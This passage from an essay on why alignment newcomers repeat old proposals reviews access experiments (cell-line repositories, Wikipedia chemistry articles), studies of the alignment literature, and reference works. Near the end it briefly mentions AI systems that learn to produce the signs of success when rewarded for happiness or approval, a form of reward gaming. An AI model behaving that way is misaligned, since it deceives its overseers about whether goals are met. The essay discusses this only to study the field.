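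### Experiments in which access changed

A better test of the transmission explanation would be to change how easily people can reach earlier work and then watch what they do. In biology, such a change in access happened partly by accident. Biologists who want to build on a paper often need the cells it describes. Biological resource centres store such material, check its identity and supply it to other researchers. In the early 1980s and again from 1994, the largest centre, the American Type Culture Collection, took over three smaller collections because their hosts were short of money or a scientist had changed jobs, not because of how useful the cells were.

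In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) matched the 108 articles that introduced these materials with 108 similar articles, normally from the same journal and year. They compared how citations changed after the move. The articles in the collection drew more than three times as many citations as their matches, so comparing totals would have credited the centre with citations due to the quality of the research. Suppose an article rose from 10 citations a year to 12 after the move, while its match fell from 4 to 3. Without the move, the article would presumably also have lost a quarter of its citations and fallen to 7.5, so the gain is 60 per cent.

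Estimates of the actual gain ran from 57 to 135 per cent, depending on the statistical model. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, the gain was about 70 per cent for articles in leading journals and 116 per cent for those in lesser-known ones. Work like Hibbard's column in a graphics periodical might gain most from a similar service.

But the cells had been publicly available before they moved to the centre. The centre made them easier to obtain and, above all, vouched for them at a time when many laboratories were unknowingly working with contaminated cell lines. Some of the increase in citations probably came from trust, which a better search tool would not provide. The increase also means that more people built on the work, not that fewer people repeated it. In an earlier talk, *A Penny for your Quotes?* (2007), Furman and Stern warned that researchers without affordable access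 must "reinvent" the wheel, but their citation data do not test this.

An experiment with Wikipedia comes closer to what a reference work does. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, paid doctoral students $100 per article to write about topics in graduate-level chemistry that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015 they posted a random half of the 43 articles and withheld the rest. The posted articles, or the pages that absorbed them, averaged more than 4,400 views a month. Thompson and Hanley then compared the wording of both sets with that of chemistry papers published before and after the posting.

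Papers drifted towards the wording of the posted articles by about one meaningful word in 830, or fewer than five words in an average chemistry paper of 3,900 words. The effect was clear in introductions, results and conclusions but not in methods sections, where researchers describe what they did. Thompson and Hanley warn against reading too much into that difference, because they looked only three to nine months ahead and chemists plan most experiments earlier than that. The estimate for methods was also about half the one for introductions, with a margin of error wide enough that the two could be equal. The experiment therefore shows that an accessible summary changes how scientists write about a subject, but leaves open whether it changes what they try.

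Papers cited in the posted articles received about 21 per cent more citations than those cited in the withheld articles, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Wording changed most among authors from the richest countries, and Thompson and Hanley could not detect a change among authors from the poorest. One would expect the opposite if expensive journals had been the main obstacle. Thompson and Hanley suggest that readers may need journal access to follow up the references, or that the topics interested chemists at rich universities more because they came from courses taught there. They could learn almost nothing from a second set of 45 articles, on econometrics, because so few people read them.

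Neither experiment counted repeated work. The study of American patents described earlier did, and it found only a modest reduction. Together, these results suggest that access has a considerable effect on whether people build on earlier work, but that better access alone would not prevent most repetition.

### What is known about alignment's literature

Studies of alignment research have mapped who writes what and with whom, but not what newcomers read. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected the field's output and found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. Researchers shared ideas through forum posts, preprints, notes and chat because these were fast. Kirchner and colleagues thought this preference for speed had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. In a survey by Thibodeau and colleagues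 the same year, about half of respondents named the Alignment Forum website as their main place for sharing research. A newcomer in 2022 who searched only academic journals would have missed much of the field's work.

More alignment work now appears at large conferences, where it is easier to count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by keywords, which for safety included "oracle AI", "tool AI" and "shutdown problem", and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. They report that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the study of present harms such as bias. A safety researcher could reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers within five co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5 per cent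 expected if the safety and ethics labels were random.

Ethics and safety researchers sometimes work on similar problems under different names. Ethics researchers study "transparency" and safety researchers study "interpretability", but both want to know what happens inside an opaque system. Someone trained in one group could easily miss the other's work, much as McGrath thought ELK researchers had overlooked existing methods in a neighbouring field.

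Roytburg and Miller's evidence for this division is weaker than their headline figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in their network, 51 per cent had published work with keywords from both fields. They also stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two groups. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors.

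The study also provides little evidence about newcomers. Roytburg and Miller excluded anyone with only one paper, which removed 78 per cent of authors, and they left out preprints that no conference had published. People also read far more work than they co-write, so a safety researcher who has never written a paper with an ethicist may still know the ethics literature well.

### Reference works and courses

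People in the field have tried several times to write down what newcomers should know. Arbital, a site Yudkowsky and others started in the 2010s, divided difficult subjects into short linked explanations. AISafety.info, formerly at stampy.ai, answers common questions. Kirchner and colleagues counted 223 entries from Arbital and 132 from AISafety.info. Introductory courses such as AI Safety Fundamentals combine a reading list with group discussion, so participants can ask whether an objection applies to their own ideas.

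The number of entries measures how much people wrote, not how much newcomers read or whether reading changed their proposals. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Roytburg and Miller measured how often people repeated old proposals before and after any of these resources appeared. The resources therefore aren't yet evidence for or against the transmission explanation. Old proposals keep arriving, but this doesn't show that the resources failed, for the same reasons that a raw count of duplicates can't measure transmission.

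The ELK contest is a better test than any of these, but entrants had to read a long and difficult report about one problem, so the results may not apply to a short answer on a website.

More recent guides serve a different purpose. Shallow Review's *Methodology* explains how its editors catalogued AI safety research from November 2024 to November 2025 by "research agenda", meaning a body of related work that may span several papers and organisations. Newcomers can use such a catalogue to check whether anyone is already working on an idea, which they need to know to follow Wentworth's advice about leaving unlikely ideas to one or two people. Because it covers only a single year's work, it is much less useful for finding out that somebody rejected the idea in 2012.

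Thompson and Hanley's method would suit the older kind of reference work. Editors could write entries on 40 known failure modes, publish a randomly chosen half, and count how often new proposals over the next year had each failure mode without mentioning it. At $100 an entry, the writing would cost $4,000, though good entries on alignment might cost more. The main difficulty would be getting enough readers. The chemistry articles needed thousands of views a month to produce a small effect. If only a hundred people read an entry, it might change several minds without the editors being able to detect it.

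### Unwritten, unfound or unconvincing

Three quite different failures can leave a newcomer without the benefit of earlier work, and each has its own remedy.

| What went wrong | Example | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the work up | The missing reply to Karnofsky's tool AI before 2012 | Paying or crediting people to write, including about failures | A better search tool |
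| Somebody wrote it up, but newcomers can't find it | Older shutdown-seeking proposals that readers remembered but couldn't locate | Entries that list every name an idea has had | Another essay under a new name |
| The newcomer found it and didn't believe it | Hibbard's answer to Yudkowsky | A better argument, or a test | Sending the same objection again |

Unwritten work is the easiest to overlook because a search finds nothing both when nobody has had the idea and when everyone who had it gave up without writing about it. Someone like Wentworth's Alice could let the next person know the idea had been tried by writing a rough page on why she stopped, which would take her much less time than the months she spent finding out.

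Work that is hard to find needs an index, ideally one organised by how proposals fail. Someone who wants to reward an AI for human happiness is unlikely to search for "approval", though much the same objection applies to rewarding it for approval. An entry on systems that learn to produce the signs of success could cover both proposals, along with "maternal instincts" and the other names people have used. People may already get some of this matching by asking language models for earlier work, provided that work is public.

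The aprotinin researchers don't fit any of the rows well. Earlier trials had been published and indexed, and there is little sign that later teams disputed the result on blood loss. Many later teams seem either not to have searched for earlier trials or to have seen no reason to report what they found. The natural remedy is to require a search, and the rise in citations of reviews is at least consistent with this requirement working. LessWrong has a similar requirement, since it rejects posts that ignore earlier discussion, but the author learns of this only after writing the post. Asking for the closest earlier proposal on the submission form would prompt authors to search sooner.

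Disbelief is the hardest of these to treat as a failure to pass on knowledge, because the knowledge did reach the newcomer. Biologists could settle doubts about a cell line by having a trusted centre test it, and Furman and Stern's citation counts suggest that this was very useful. No centre can certify that an objection to an alignment proposal is sound, and a newcomer who rejects an objection may be right. In the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, researchers could train small systems using a recogniser of happiness and see what they produce. Both sides would learn more from this than from being shown the 2006 argument again, although neither could be sure that a far more capable system would behave the same way.
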